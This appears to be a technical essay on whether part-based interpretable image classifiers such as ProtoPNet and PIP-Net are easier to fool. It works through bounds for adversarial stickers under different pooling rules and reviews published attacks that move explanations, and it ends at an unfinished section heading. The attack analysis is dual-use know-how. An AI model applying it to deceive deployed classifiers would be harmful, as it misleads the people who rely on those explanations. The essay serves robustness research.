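# Are interpretable models that fire on any matching part easier to manipulate?

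## How part-based models decide and how they can be attacked

Part-based image classifiers are neural networks that classify images by comparing regions of an image with characteristic parts, such as the head of one species of sparrow or the headlight of a car. Researchers build them so that people can check the result. Besides the label that an ordinary network returns, a part-based one returns the regions that counted towards the label and the stored part that each region resembled. Such models are a type of interpretable model (many papers write "intrinsically" or "inherently" interpretable), in which the explanation is a piece of the computation rather than an account fitted to it afterwards.

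Many part-based models treat a part as present if any one region of the image matches it well. Someone who wants a bird classifier to mistake a sparrow for a cardinal might therefore be able to leave the sparrow alone and put a red sticker on the branch beside it. The classifier could detect the sticker as a red beak if the network turns the sticker and a real beak into similar numbers. Whether this works, and whether the one-match rule is the cause when it does, depends on how the model computes its scores.

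### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network", in *This Looks Like That* and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. Most later part-based models descend from it.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels first goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a stored vector of the same length that stands for an image part. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, so 2,000 for the birds, and it computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell. A formula then turns each distance into a similarity:

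similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score rises steeply as d² approaches zero, so a cell very close to a prototype scores much higher than one that is only roughly near it. The similarity is about 0.7 at d² = 1, 2.4 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, and with ε set to 0.0001 an exact match would score 9.2.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, and ProtoPNet keeps only the largest. Combining the scores of all cells into one number is called pooling, and keeping the largest is max pooling. The largest score exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one score does, so a prototype counts as present if any region matches it, which is what existential evidence means here. ProtoPNet has no actual threshold (its scores are graded, and "present" is shorthand for a high one), but the same logic applies. The other 48 similarities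 don't affect the score. An attacker can therefore raise a prototype's score by making one cell match well, but to lower it they must weaken the match in every cell that matches well. Standard networks such as ResNet and DenseNet average over the grid at this point, so every cell counts a little.

In the last step, the model computes a weighted sum of similarity scores for each class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and one of 4.392 between its wing and a stored wing. The model multiplies these scores and those of the species' other prototypes by their weights, and the results make up nearly all of the woodpecker total. It then picks the species with the highest total. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other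 species. A final round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because the designers wanted each classification to depend on what the image contains. This helps a sticker attack, because a false beak adds to the cardinal's total while the sparrow's real wings and tail subtract almost nothing from it, though they still add to the sparrow's own total.

A person can't recognise a beak from a list of 256 numbers, so ProtoPNet uses a step called prototype projection to link each prototype to a training image. Partway through training, each prototype is replaced by the nearest feature vector that the encoder produces for any cell of any training image of the same species. The prototype is then identical to the feature vector of one cell in a real photograph, and the model can display that photograph with a box around the part. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move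 only a little in this step, confident correct predictions do not change. To place the box, their software enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values. Any description of the part, such as "red beak", comes from a person looking at the box.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear sum, the decision depends on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third depends on what the encoder has learned. Training encourages it with one loss term that draws at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of its own class and another that pushes cells away from the prototypes of other classes. But both terms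 apply only to the training photographs, so they don't directly constrain how the encoder responds to a sticker that an attacker designs later.

### Variations on the rule

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) drops the stored vectors. Each number in a cell's vector is instead the score of one prototype, and the grid is finer, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells depending on the encoder. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one, divides each cell among the prototypes, so if one prototype gets 0.95 of a cell, all the others together get 0.05. Max pooling then takes each prototype's highest share anywhere on the grid as its presence score, between 0 and 1. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the presence scores, with no negative weights. An image without any familiar part should therefore score near zero for every class, which the designers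 intended as a way for the model to abstain.

They also wanted the presence of one part not to affect the scores of other parts. They cite a known failure of ordinary networks, in which placing a guitar in front of a monkey changes the prediction to "human". Independent scores protect against that sort of confusion, but not against an added object that brings evidence of its own. Nauta and colleagues note that PIP-Net registers whether a prototype is present, not how many times it appears.

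ProtoPool, a relative of ProtoPNet, changes the pooling slightly by subtracting the average similarity over the grid from the maximum (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). If anything, this favours a prototype that matches strongly in one place over one that matches a bit everywhere.

ProtoViT, introduced by Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, matches each prototype to several cells of the image instead of one. It uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector, or token, for each, plus a "class token" that summarises the whole image. The model subtracts the class token from each of the others before comparing them with the prototypes. Each prototype consists of K sub-prototypes. The matching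 procedure finds the closest pair of sub-prototype and token, sets both aside, then looks for the next closest pair among tokens near the last one, and continues until every sub-prototype has a partner. Each pair contributes a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, so the sum runs from −K to K. (A learned switch can drop superfluous sub-prototypes, in which case the model rescales the sum.) A match anywhere in the image still counts as evidence, but it must now involve a group of tokens. An attacker therefore has to imitate several tokens at once, though one sticker can cover them all because they must be neighbours.

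*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, which has no prototypes and averages local evidence instead of taking its maximum. BagNet computes evidence for every class from each small square of the image separately, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and takes the mean over all squares. Because the mean and the classifier are both linear, each square's contribution can be traced exactly. With 33-pixel squares, the right label was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Unlike PIP-Net, BagNet is sensitive to how many times a part appears. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Each square's score is divided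 by the total number of squares, so the effect of one square on the mean depends on both that number and the size of its score.

### Concepts without places

A concept bottleneck model comes closest to outputting "red beak", because people choose and name its concepts in advance. The network first predicts those concepts from the image, then predicts the class from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for the same 200 bird species. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how this affects the predicted class.

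This design does not require any image region to match a stored part. Koh and colleagues retrained a standard image network, Inception-v3, to output the 112 attributes, without computing a similarity map or taking a maximum over stored parts. Their labels did not require local evidence either. Because individual annotations were noisy, they gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", presumably including one whose wings are out of the frame. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the crow and outputting the attributes assigned to crows.

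Later work suggests that something like this happens. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues altered parts of the input that were irrelevant to a concept and found that many models changed their prediction of the concept anyway. A concept bottleneck model can therefore be open to manipulation even without an existential rule. A sticker might switch on "red beak" in such a model, but it would do so through whatever the network associates with red beaks, so it need not resemble a beak or sit anywhere in particular.

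### What a cell depends on

Far more of the image can influence a ProtoPNet grid cell than the boxes in its explanations suggest. The image is 224 pixels wide and the grid is 7 cells wide, so each cell's position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the image. But each layer of the encoder mixes neighbouring positions, so after dozens of layers a cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is much larger. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports the average receptive field for the encoders that ProtoPNet and its successors use. For most of them it is the entire image, and the smallest, for VGG19, is about 70 per cent of the image.

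The score behind a box around the beak can thus also depend on the tail, the branch and the sky. The box is placed by enlarging the grid to the size of the image, which assumes that each cell describes the part of the image at the same position. Carmichael and colleagues point out that simply transposing the grid inside the network would break this assumption. Max pooling ignores position, so with ProtoPNet's one-cell prototypes every score would stay the same, but the boxes would land in the wrong places.

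But a receptive field is only an upper limit, and distant pixels may have little effect in ordinary images. Brendel and Bethge masked separate squares of an image and found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19, but more in deeper networks. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since an attacker can search for the unusual pixels that do have distant effects.

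It is hard to judge whether the one-match rule makes a model easier to manipulate, because a sticker's effect also depends on the receptive field. In BagNet, a sticker can alter only the squares that overlap it. In a ProtoPNet whose cells depend on the whole image, the same sticker can shift all 49 feature vectors, including the one over the real beak. If the prediction then flips, max pooling may have contributed little to the change.

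### Means, knowledge and goals of an attacker

Attacks on these models differ in what the attacker can change. A small perturbation changes many pixels, each too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial patch, such as the sticker in the opening example, can change one small region without limit but leaves the rest of the image alone. Tom Brown, Dandelion Mané and three colleagues described such patches in 2017, and work on defences such as *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) still builds on their paper. Other attackers act before the model is in use. They can poison its training to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. They can also edit the finished model, for instance by replacing its prototypes.

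A patch and a trigger can look the same, such as a coloured square in the corner of a picture, but be evidence of different things. The patch exploits what the model learned from clean data, while the trigger works because someone trained the model to respond to it. A model of almost any design might learn such a response.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute which pixel changes would raise a given similarity. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and typically has to submit images and observe the model's answers. White-box tests are harsher, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do with a printed image.

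An attacker of an ordinary classifier nearly always aims for a wrong class. With an interpretable model, the attacker can also target the explanation, and either the class or the explanation can change without the other. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added faint noise to bird photographs until ProtoPNet located a bird's head on its stomach, with a high similarity score, while the predicted species stayed correct. The reverse is probably worse in practice, because when the class changes but the explanation still looks plausible, a doctor or inspector who checks the explanation finds nothing wrong. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal. Since the goals differ, success rates from different studies may not be comparable.

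### The claim that interpretable models are safer

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe a common belief that interpretable models are more robust to accidental errors and deliberate manipulation. A decent argument for this belief is that if the explanation is part of the computation, tampering should leave a trace in the explanation. For example, if the model matched a sticker to a cardinal's beak, the explanation would show a box around the sticker next to a picture of the beak, and anyone who looked would notice the tampering.

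*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that part-based models might resist attack better because the attacker would have to manipulate the explanation too. The researchers trained one on ballot images and attacked its predictions without access to its parameters. Measured by accuracy, the model was as vulnerable as conventional ones. This is evidence against the idea that the architecture makes wrong answers harder to cause. But the hypothesis is only partly tested, because an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can ignore the explanation, and accuracy does not measure whether a person reading the explanations would have caught the fraud.

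The doubt about the claim has two sources, the encoder and the existential rule. ProtoPNet compares feature vectors rather than pictures, and two regions can have nearly the same vector without looking alike to anyone. Brendel and Bethge raised this in a footnote about an early version of ProtoPNet, and Hoffmann and colleagues made it their main point. On this view, the stored pictures reassure people about a similarity that exists only inside the network, and changing the pooling rule would not help. Under the existential rule, a single false match is enough, however many other regions fail to match. This would remain a weakness even if the encoder's similarity scores agreed exactly with human judgment, because a well-printed picture of a red beak does look like a red beak.

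A successful attack on ProtoPNet does not by itself show whether the weakness comes from the encoder or the pooling, because ProtoPNet has both. A cleaner test keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the pooling.

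## How much one altered region can change under each pooling rule

We can work out part of the answer without training a model, by calculating how far the pooled score can move under each rule when an attacker rewrites k of the n cells in a finished grid of scores. We assume for now that each cell depends only on its own small square of the image, as in BagNet, so a sticker changes only the cells it touches. Most prototype networks violate this assumption badly, but it separates the effect of the pooling rule from the effect of the encoder.

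These results are upper limits. They assume the attacker can give a controlled cell any score that the formula permits, but there may be no pattern of pixels for which a real encoder produces that score.

### From pixels to cells

An attacker chooses the size of a sticker, which then determines k. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the conversion. If the sticker is p pixels wide, each cell's receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, then the number of cells that the sticker can touch in each direction is at most

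(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up.

Suppose each cell of ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid depended only on its own 32-pixel square of the picture. A square sticker 32 pixels wide could then touch up to four cells, if it lay across a corner. A sticker 39 pixels wide, about 3 per cent of the picture, could touch nine of the 49 cells, or 18 per cent. The share of cells is larger than the share of pixels because a cell counts as touched even if the sticker covers only the edge of its square.

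On finer grids the squares overlap. The ResNet version of PIP-Net has 28 by 28 cells, and Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* that each cell still corresponds to a 32-pixel square, so neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart. A single pixel then lies in up to 16 squares, and the 39-pixel sticker touches up to 81 of the 784. Assuming that an attacker alters exactly one cell is therefore a simplification on such a grid.

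### The maximum and the mean

Suppose one cell's score for a prototype rises by t in a grid of n cells. The mean rises by t/n. The maximum rises by t if that cell already had the highest score. If another cell had the highest score, the maximum rises only by the amount the new score exceeds it, if any. When k cells each rise by t, the mean rises by kt/n, but the maximum still rises by at most t. Under max pooling, a second forged cell therefore adds nothing to the same prototype's score, though the attacker can use it to imitate a different prototype.

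Two other rules lie between these or combine them. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses a ProtoPNet that separates malignant from benign cases and averages the top 5 per cent of cells, which on a 7-by-7 grid would be two or three. ProtoPool subtracts the mean from the maximum. For a grid of 49 cells in which the altered cells match perfectly (a score of 1) and all the others not at all (0), the pooled scores are:

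| Rule | 1 altered cell | 3 altered cells | 9 altered cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the three highest | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The mean divides real evidence by n just as it divides forged evidence, so a real beak that fills one cell also adds only 0.02. The mean is therefore not 49 times safer. Its protection depends on how many cells contain real evidence. If twenty cells support the sparrow class, one forged cell is a small share of the evidence under the mean, but if only the beak supports it, one forged beak can match it. Under the maximum, a forged cell counts as much as a real part, however much of the picture the real part fills. The mean therefore protects models that collect evidence from all over the image, and does much less for a model that looks for a few small, characteristic parts.

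The mean also needs a limit on the score of a single cell, which ordinary networks don't have. If the right class leads by an average of 0.5 per cell over 49 cells, its total lead is 24.5, and one altered cell can reverse the answer if it favours the wrong class by more than the combined lead of the other 48. Xiang and colleagues plotted the evidence at each cell of an attacked ResNet-50, which averages over its grid, and found that patches tend to create extremely large values for the wrong class.

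Averaging the top 5 per cent helps only against very small stickers. On the 28-by-28 grid, 5 per cent is 39 cells, and the 39-pixel sticker can touch 81, enough to fill the whole average with forged scores. To touch fewer than 39 cells, a sticker would have to be at most 17 pixels wide, covering about 0.6 per cent of the picture. ProtoPool's rule gives little protection, since one cell that rises by t to a new maximum lifts the pooled score by up to t(1 − 1/n). *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of recent prototype networks, and nearly all of them still use the maximum, with ProtoPool the exception.

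### Making a part fire and silencing it

Max pooling works like a logical "or", so an attacker can make a part fire by forging one cell, but can stop a real part from firing only by lowering every cell that supports it. For example, a bird's two wings may both match the same wing prototype, in which case a sticker over one wing changes little. On an overlapping grid, even a single eye can lie inside several squares, although those squares are neighbours and one sticker may cover them all. Under mean pooling, raising and lowering a cell by the same amount have equal and opposite effects, so adding t to one cell and subtracting t from another cancel exactly.

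Because ProtoPool subtracts the mean, an attacker can also lower a part's pooled score without altering the part, by raising its prototype's score elsewhere in the image. For example, if one cell matches the beak prototype perfectly and no other cell matches at all, the pooled score is 0.98. Raising nine other cells to almost the same level lowers the pooled score to 0.80, which is a small effect.

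A rule that a single cell can trigger is useful in medical imaging, where the signs of disease may occupy a tiny part of the image. Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020), in *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, classify slides of tissue that software has cut into small tiles, sometimes tens of thousands per slide. A slide counts as positive if at least one tile contains tumour. With the mean, the many healthy tiles outweigh the few that show cancer, and the model misses it. With the maximum, one healthy tile with a wrongly high score makes the whole slide positive. In 25 of the 42 positive slides in their test set, tumour occupied at most 1 per cent of the tiles, so the mean would divide the evidence from those tiles by a hundred or more.

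False positives can occur without an attacker. If each cell independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, a 49-cell grid would produce at least one in about 5 per cent of images and a 784-cell grid in about 54 per cent. These figures are rough because errors in neighbouring cells are surely correlated, but they show why a finer grid can be a disadvantage under this rule. An attacker who can put the sticker anywhere benefits in a similar way, because only the most favourable position has to work.

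As a compromise, Gildenblat and colleagues propose running the network repeatedly with random units switched off, multiplying each tile's score by a measure of its stability across runs, and basing the prediction on the tile with the highest product. An attacker would then need to forge a score that is both high and stable. The prediction still depends on one tile, so the evidence remains existential.

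Nauta and colleagues, who designed PIP-Net, treat the same property as a strength. For their supplement, they pasted an animal of a second breed into photographs of pets, and PIP-Net found evidence for both breeds even though it had trained on pictures of single animals. That is the right response when the picture contains two animals, but the second breed's score rises in the same way when the new region isn't an animal but produces similar features in the encoder.

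### How high a forged match can score

In most prototype networks, a cell's score has a ceiling, which limits t. ProtoPNet's similarity peaks at log(1/ε), when the match is exact. With ε at 0.0001, this ceiling is 9.2. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) uses 0.00001 in a related network, which gives a ceiling of 11.5. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds 2.3. The purpose of ε is to keep the formula finite, but it also sets the largest score that a forger can reach, though probably few people choose it with that in mind.

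Real parts usually score well below this ceiling. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a stored head of its own species and 1.447 to a stored head of a Brewer's sparrow. An exact forgery of the stored Brewer's sparrow head would raise the second score by 7.8, about three times the 2.5 difference between the two scores. A forged part can therefore score higher than a real one in ProtoPNet. This is much less of a concern in PIP-Net, where a prototype's presence cannot exceed 1 and a clearly visible real part should already score close to that. ProtoViT's sum over four sub-prototypes cannot exceed 4.

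These are ceilings for one prototype, and a single ProtoPNet cell can raise several. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use the triangle inequality to relate a cell's distances to different prototypes. For a cell z and prototypes p and q,

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

If the cell lies exactly on p, its distance to q equals the distance between the two prototypes. Suppose the cardinal has four head prototypes, each at a squared distance of 0.01 from the others. A forged cell that matches one exactly scores 9.2 on it and 4.6 on each of the other three, for a total of 23. If all ten prototypes of the species were identical, one cell could score 92 in total. The triangle inequality also limits the attacker. If two prototypes are 2 apart and the cell is within 0.1 of the first, it is at least 1.9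 from the second and scores at most about 0.24 on it.

ProtoPNet does learn clusters of similar prototypes. For one photograph of a cardinal, Chen and colleagues show that the three nearest prototypes are all heads and all respond to the bird's head. Nauta and colleagues also found what look like duplicates among ProtoPNet's prototypes. Duplicates count a real head several times, just as they would a fake one. The outcome therefore depends more on a few cells, and a sticker on the sparrow's head can remove several matches at once.

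Prototypes of different species can also lie close together. Nakka and Salzmann mapped the prototypes of twelve bird species into two dimensions and found the species poorly separated. If a sparrow's head prototype lies next to a cardinal's, a small shift in one feature vector may be enough to turn evidence for one species into evidence for the other. Two-dimensional maps distort distances, so this result is only suggestive evidence of a weakness. Crowding also makes a targeted attack less precise, because a feature vector near the cardinal's prototype will also activate any nearby prototypes of other species.

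Soria and colleagues use a toy model with four cells and five prototypes to tell royal penguins from emperor penguins. A royal beak matches with a score of 8, and after weighting the royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. They then raise the score of the emperor's beak from 1 to 6 and the score of its yellow neck patch from 3 to 7. The emperor now wins by 137 to 115, although the royal beak is still the strongest match. They use this to show that an explanation listing only the top match would be the same for both answers. An attacker could produce both changes by altering one cell that contributes nothing essential to the royal penguin's score, if the two emperor prototypes are close enough together (within about 0.08 of each other, using ProtoPNet's formula with ε at 0.0001). Otherwise the attacker needs to alter two cells.

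Replacing the maximum with the mean doesn't protect this model. With the same weights, the royal penguin leads 45 to 18.5 before the change to one cell, and the emperor wins 48.5 to 45 after it. Adding 45 empty cells to the grid wouldn't help, because every mean would shrink by the same factor. The mean gives little protection when most of the evidence for a class comes from one cell, as it does for the royal penguin.

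### What negative weights add

Under ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5, a forged beak that adds t to one of the cardinal's prototype scores also takes 0.5t from the sparrow's total, so the gap closes by 1.5t. The negative weights don't make the attack easier, because they also make the clean gap 1.5 times as large. If S is the sum of a species' own prototype scores and T is the sum over all prototypes, the species' total is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. T is the same for every species, so the ranking depends on S alone, as it would without the negative weights.

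Negative weights matter when they are uneven. An attacker would look for a prototype with a large positive weight for the cardinal and a strongly negative one for the sparrow. They could also forge a part of a third species if it counts heavily against the sparrow. In a finished ProtoPNet, negative weights are close to zero, so a forged part can do little to lower the sparrow's score. PIP-Net has no negative weights, so an attacker can lower a class's score only by removing some of its parts.

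### A worked example in PIP-Net

In PIP-Net a cell's shares sum to 1, so it can't fully excite one prototype without leaving nothing for the others. Soria and colleagues (2026) call this a conservation of probability mass and use it to bound what the prototypes outside an explanation could still contribute. It also limits an attacker. Altering k cells gives the attacker k units to distribute, and no prototype can use more than one of them. The best the attacker can do is give a full unit to each of the k prototypes with the largest weights for the target class, which adds at most the sum of those weights to the class's score.

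Suppose an image of class A contains three parts, each with a presence of 1 and a weight of 2, so A scores 6. Class B has two prototypes, with weights 5 and 3, and neither is present.

- The attacker alters one cell away from A's parts. B gets at most 5, and A still wins with 6.
- The attacker alters one cell that holds one of A's parts. A drops to 4 and B can reach 5, so B wins. If the same part also appears elsewhere in the image, A keeps its 6 and wins.
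- The attacker alters two cells anywhere. B can reach 8 and wins, even if all of A's parts stay visible.

The second case shows how position matters under an existential rule. A sticker that forges one part also hides another when placed over it.

An imperfect forgery can still succeed. In the second case, if the altered cell gives a share x to B's stronger prototype and the rest to prototypes that matter to neither class, B wins once 5x exceeds 4, so x must be above 0.8. If the rest goes to B's other prototype, x only has to be slightly more than half, but if it stays with A's hidden part, x has to exceed 0.86. Shares this high are normal for PIP-Net, because Nauta and colleagues train it with a loss that is lowest when two altered views of the same region both give their whole share to the same prototype. PIP-Net also ignores presence scores below 0.1 at test time, so an attacker can't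 raise a class's score by adding up many faint matches.

How much the limit restricts an attack depends on k and on the number of parts behind a typical decision. For PIP-Net on the bird photographs, Nauta and colleagues count about four prototypes present for the predicted class. Even a one-pixel sticker affects up to 16 cells on the 28-by-28 grid, in theory enough to supply every part of such a class. Neighbouring cells cover nearly the same pixels, so one pixel is unlikely to imitate four different parts in a real encoder. With a sticker of realistic size, however, the limit of one unit per cell rarely constrains the attack. The remaining limits are the sum of B's weights and what the encoder registers as a match.

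### A mean with clipped scores

Clipping forces each score into a fixed range and so repairs the mean's main weakness. Take a grid of 49 cells, each with a score for every class, and clip all the scores to between −1 and 1. Suppose the right class leads its closest rival by 0.5 in every cell. In an altered cell the attacker can at worst set the right class to −1 and the rival to 1, which is a deficit of 2. With k altered cells, the right class still wins if

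(49 − k) × 0.5 > 2k.

This holds up to k = 9, because 40 × 0.5 = 20 exceeds 9 × 2 = 18. It fails at k = 10, because 39 × 0.5 = 19.5 is less than 10 × 2 = 20. If each cell saw only its own 32-pixel square, a sticker up to 65 pixels wide could touch at most nine cells, so such a sticker, covering up to about 8 per cent of the picture, could not change the answer. Max pooling of the same class scores gives no guarantee here, because one altered cell can raise the rival's score to 1, and the right class can at best tie with it.

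The figure of nine cells assumes that the lead is spread evenly. If the same total lead of 24.5 is concentrated in a few cells, with a lead of 2 in each, a sticker on one of them turns +2 into −2 and reduces the total lead by 4. The answer is certain to survive only six altered cells, since 6 × 4 = 24 is below 24.5 and 7 × 4 = 28 is above it. A clipped mean is therefore also weaker when a small part decides the class, though it fails gradually as the sticker grows.

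Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, prove a general version of this argument. It covers any pooling rule that never lowers a class's result when one of its cell scores rises. For each possible position of the patch, one sets every cell within reach to its worst value, 0 for the right class and 1 for the others, and pools again. If the right class still wins for all positions, no patch of that size can change the answer. When the rule is a sum, the test becomes very simple: the leads in the cells out of reach must add up to more than the number of cells within reach. (The factor of 2 in the example above disappears because their scores run from 0 to 1.)

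The maximum satisfies their condition on the pooling rule, so the argument also applies to it. But if the model takes the maximum of class scores directly, no image can pass, because any patch that reaches one cell puts every rival at 1. Prototype networks do somewhat better because they take the maximum for each part and then add up the parts. In the PIP-Net example, class A provably stayed ahead when one cell away from its own parts was altered. Evidence that a part appears somewhere in the image can therefore still give a class a guaranteed margin if the class has several parts and its rivals' weights are small.

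### When a patch reaches every cell

All these limits depend on how many cells a patch leaves unaffected, and with large receptive fields there may be none. Xiang and colleagues give the receptive field of ResNet-50 as 483 pixels wide, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, even a pixel in one corner lies within the field of every cell. VGG19 had the smallest average field in the comparison by Carmichael and colleagues, but an average pixel can still influence about 70 per cent of its cells, or 34 of 49. The clipped mean in the example tolerates changes to only nine.

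When k = n, the clipped mean has no unaltered cells to offset the altered ones, and an attacker could in principle reverse all 49. Max pooling also loses its asymmetry, because silencing a part no longer requires a sticker on every region that shows it. A sticker on the branch can weaken the match at the beak and at both wings without covering any of them. In the PIP-Net example, a sticker well away from the bird could reduce A from 6 to 0 and raise B to 8. In ProtoPNet, each of the cardinal's ten prototypes could match a different cell, so a total of 92 would no longer require the matching cells to be close together.

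The only limits that still hold are the maximum scores, which are log(1/ε) for a ProtoPNet similarity and 1 for a PIP-Net presence, regardless of the encoder's output. They limit how high the rival class's score can rise, but they don't usefully limit how far the correct class's score can fall. Its total can drop to zero, which is lower than almost any rival's total.

A patch near the edge of a cell's receptive field may have very little influence on that cell, because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a feature depends exponentially more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. They also tested a patch covering 3 per cent of the pixels against ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The share of cells that favoured a wrong class when read on their own rose from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent, so the patch turned a net 24.5 per cent of the cells from right to wrong. That is fewer than it could reach,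 but more than the 18 per cent that the clipped mean in the example can withstand.

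## Attacks on the input of trained prototype networks

The limits above assume that an attacker can give a cell any score the formula permits. Experiments are needed to test whether a real encoder allows this. Researchers alter an image given to a trained network and record any change in the predicted class and the explanation. Nearly all such experiments on prototype networks use small perturbations. Very few use patches, for which the pooling rule should matter most.

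### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues started from a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that matched it well, for instance a head that the network had found on the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would make the network find the same head somewhere else. Call the cells with the strongest match S and the cells where the match should appear N. The noise should make this difference as large as possible:

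(mean similarity over N) − (mean similarity over S)

Raising the first term forges a match, and lowering the second erases the real one.

The attack is white-box and uses projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the difference and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues took 40 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so no colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale could change by more than 8. They altered only the regions that affect the two similarities, but the budget makes this a small perturbation rather than a patch.

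They ran the attack on three ProtoPNets, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as encoders. In their examples, the box moves to a part of the bird that looks nothing like the prototype, and the forged matches score high (they consider 4 or more very high for these networks). The predicted species stayed correct each time, so the attack changed only the explanation.

The attack's objective has no term to preserve the predicted class. The class can still stay the same because max pooling discards position, so a head prototype that scores 4 on the stomach adds as much to the species' total as one that scores 4 on the head. Mean pooling also discards position, but no single cell determines the score, so there is no one cell to draw a box around.

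Hoffmann and colleagues tested the attack on 200 test photographs that the network classified correctly, targeting the five best-matching prototypes in each. They counted a photograph as a success if the attack made the similarity at the new place exceed the similarity at the old one for at least one of the five prototypes. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

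This test is lenient. Since one prototype in five is enough, the success rate for a single prototype could in principle be as low as 20 per cent with ResNet-18. The test also compares two places, so noise can pass by erasing the real match without forging a good one. The examples show that strong forgeries exist, but the success rates don't measure how common they are.

Hoffmann and colleagues also ran the ordinary version of the attack, which tries to make the network predict a wrong species, with the same budget and ten steps. Accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent for both encoders. Such failures are common. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that white-box attacks can bring even very accurate networks of other designs close to zero accuracy.

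### The same network after adversarial training

The next experiment gives more evidence about the cause. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the two ResNet versions again on attacked photographs, using a one-step attack that starts from a random point and takes little compute. It was not obvious that this would help, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its predicted class when noise is added, and the head-on-stomach attack doesn't change the predicted class.

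| Encoder and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

All four networks use max pooling, so max pooling alone can't explain a rate of 99.5 per cent. Training that changed what the encoder responds to removed most of the weakness, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. On this task, which has 200 species, the network went from misnaming one bird in four or five to misnaming more than two in five.

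The comparison is imperfect because each network was attacked on photographs that it had itself classified correctly, and the adversarially trained networks classify fewer correctly. Their 200 photographs may therefore have been easier, with matches that were harder to move. This flaw is probably too small to explain a fall of more than 60 points.

The remaining 34 and 27 per cent could be due to the encoder, which the low accuracy under attack suggests is still too sensitive. They could also be due to how the location of a maximum behaves, which would remain a problem with a much better encoder.

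### Moving an explanation that has no regions

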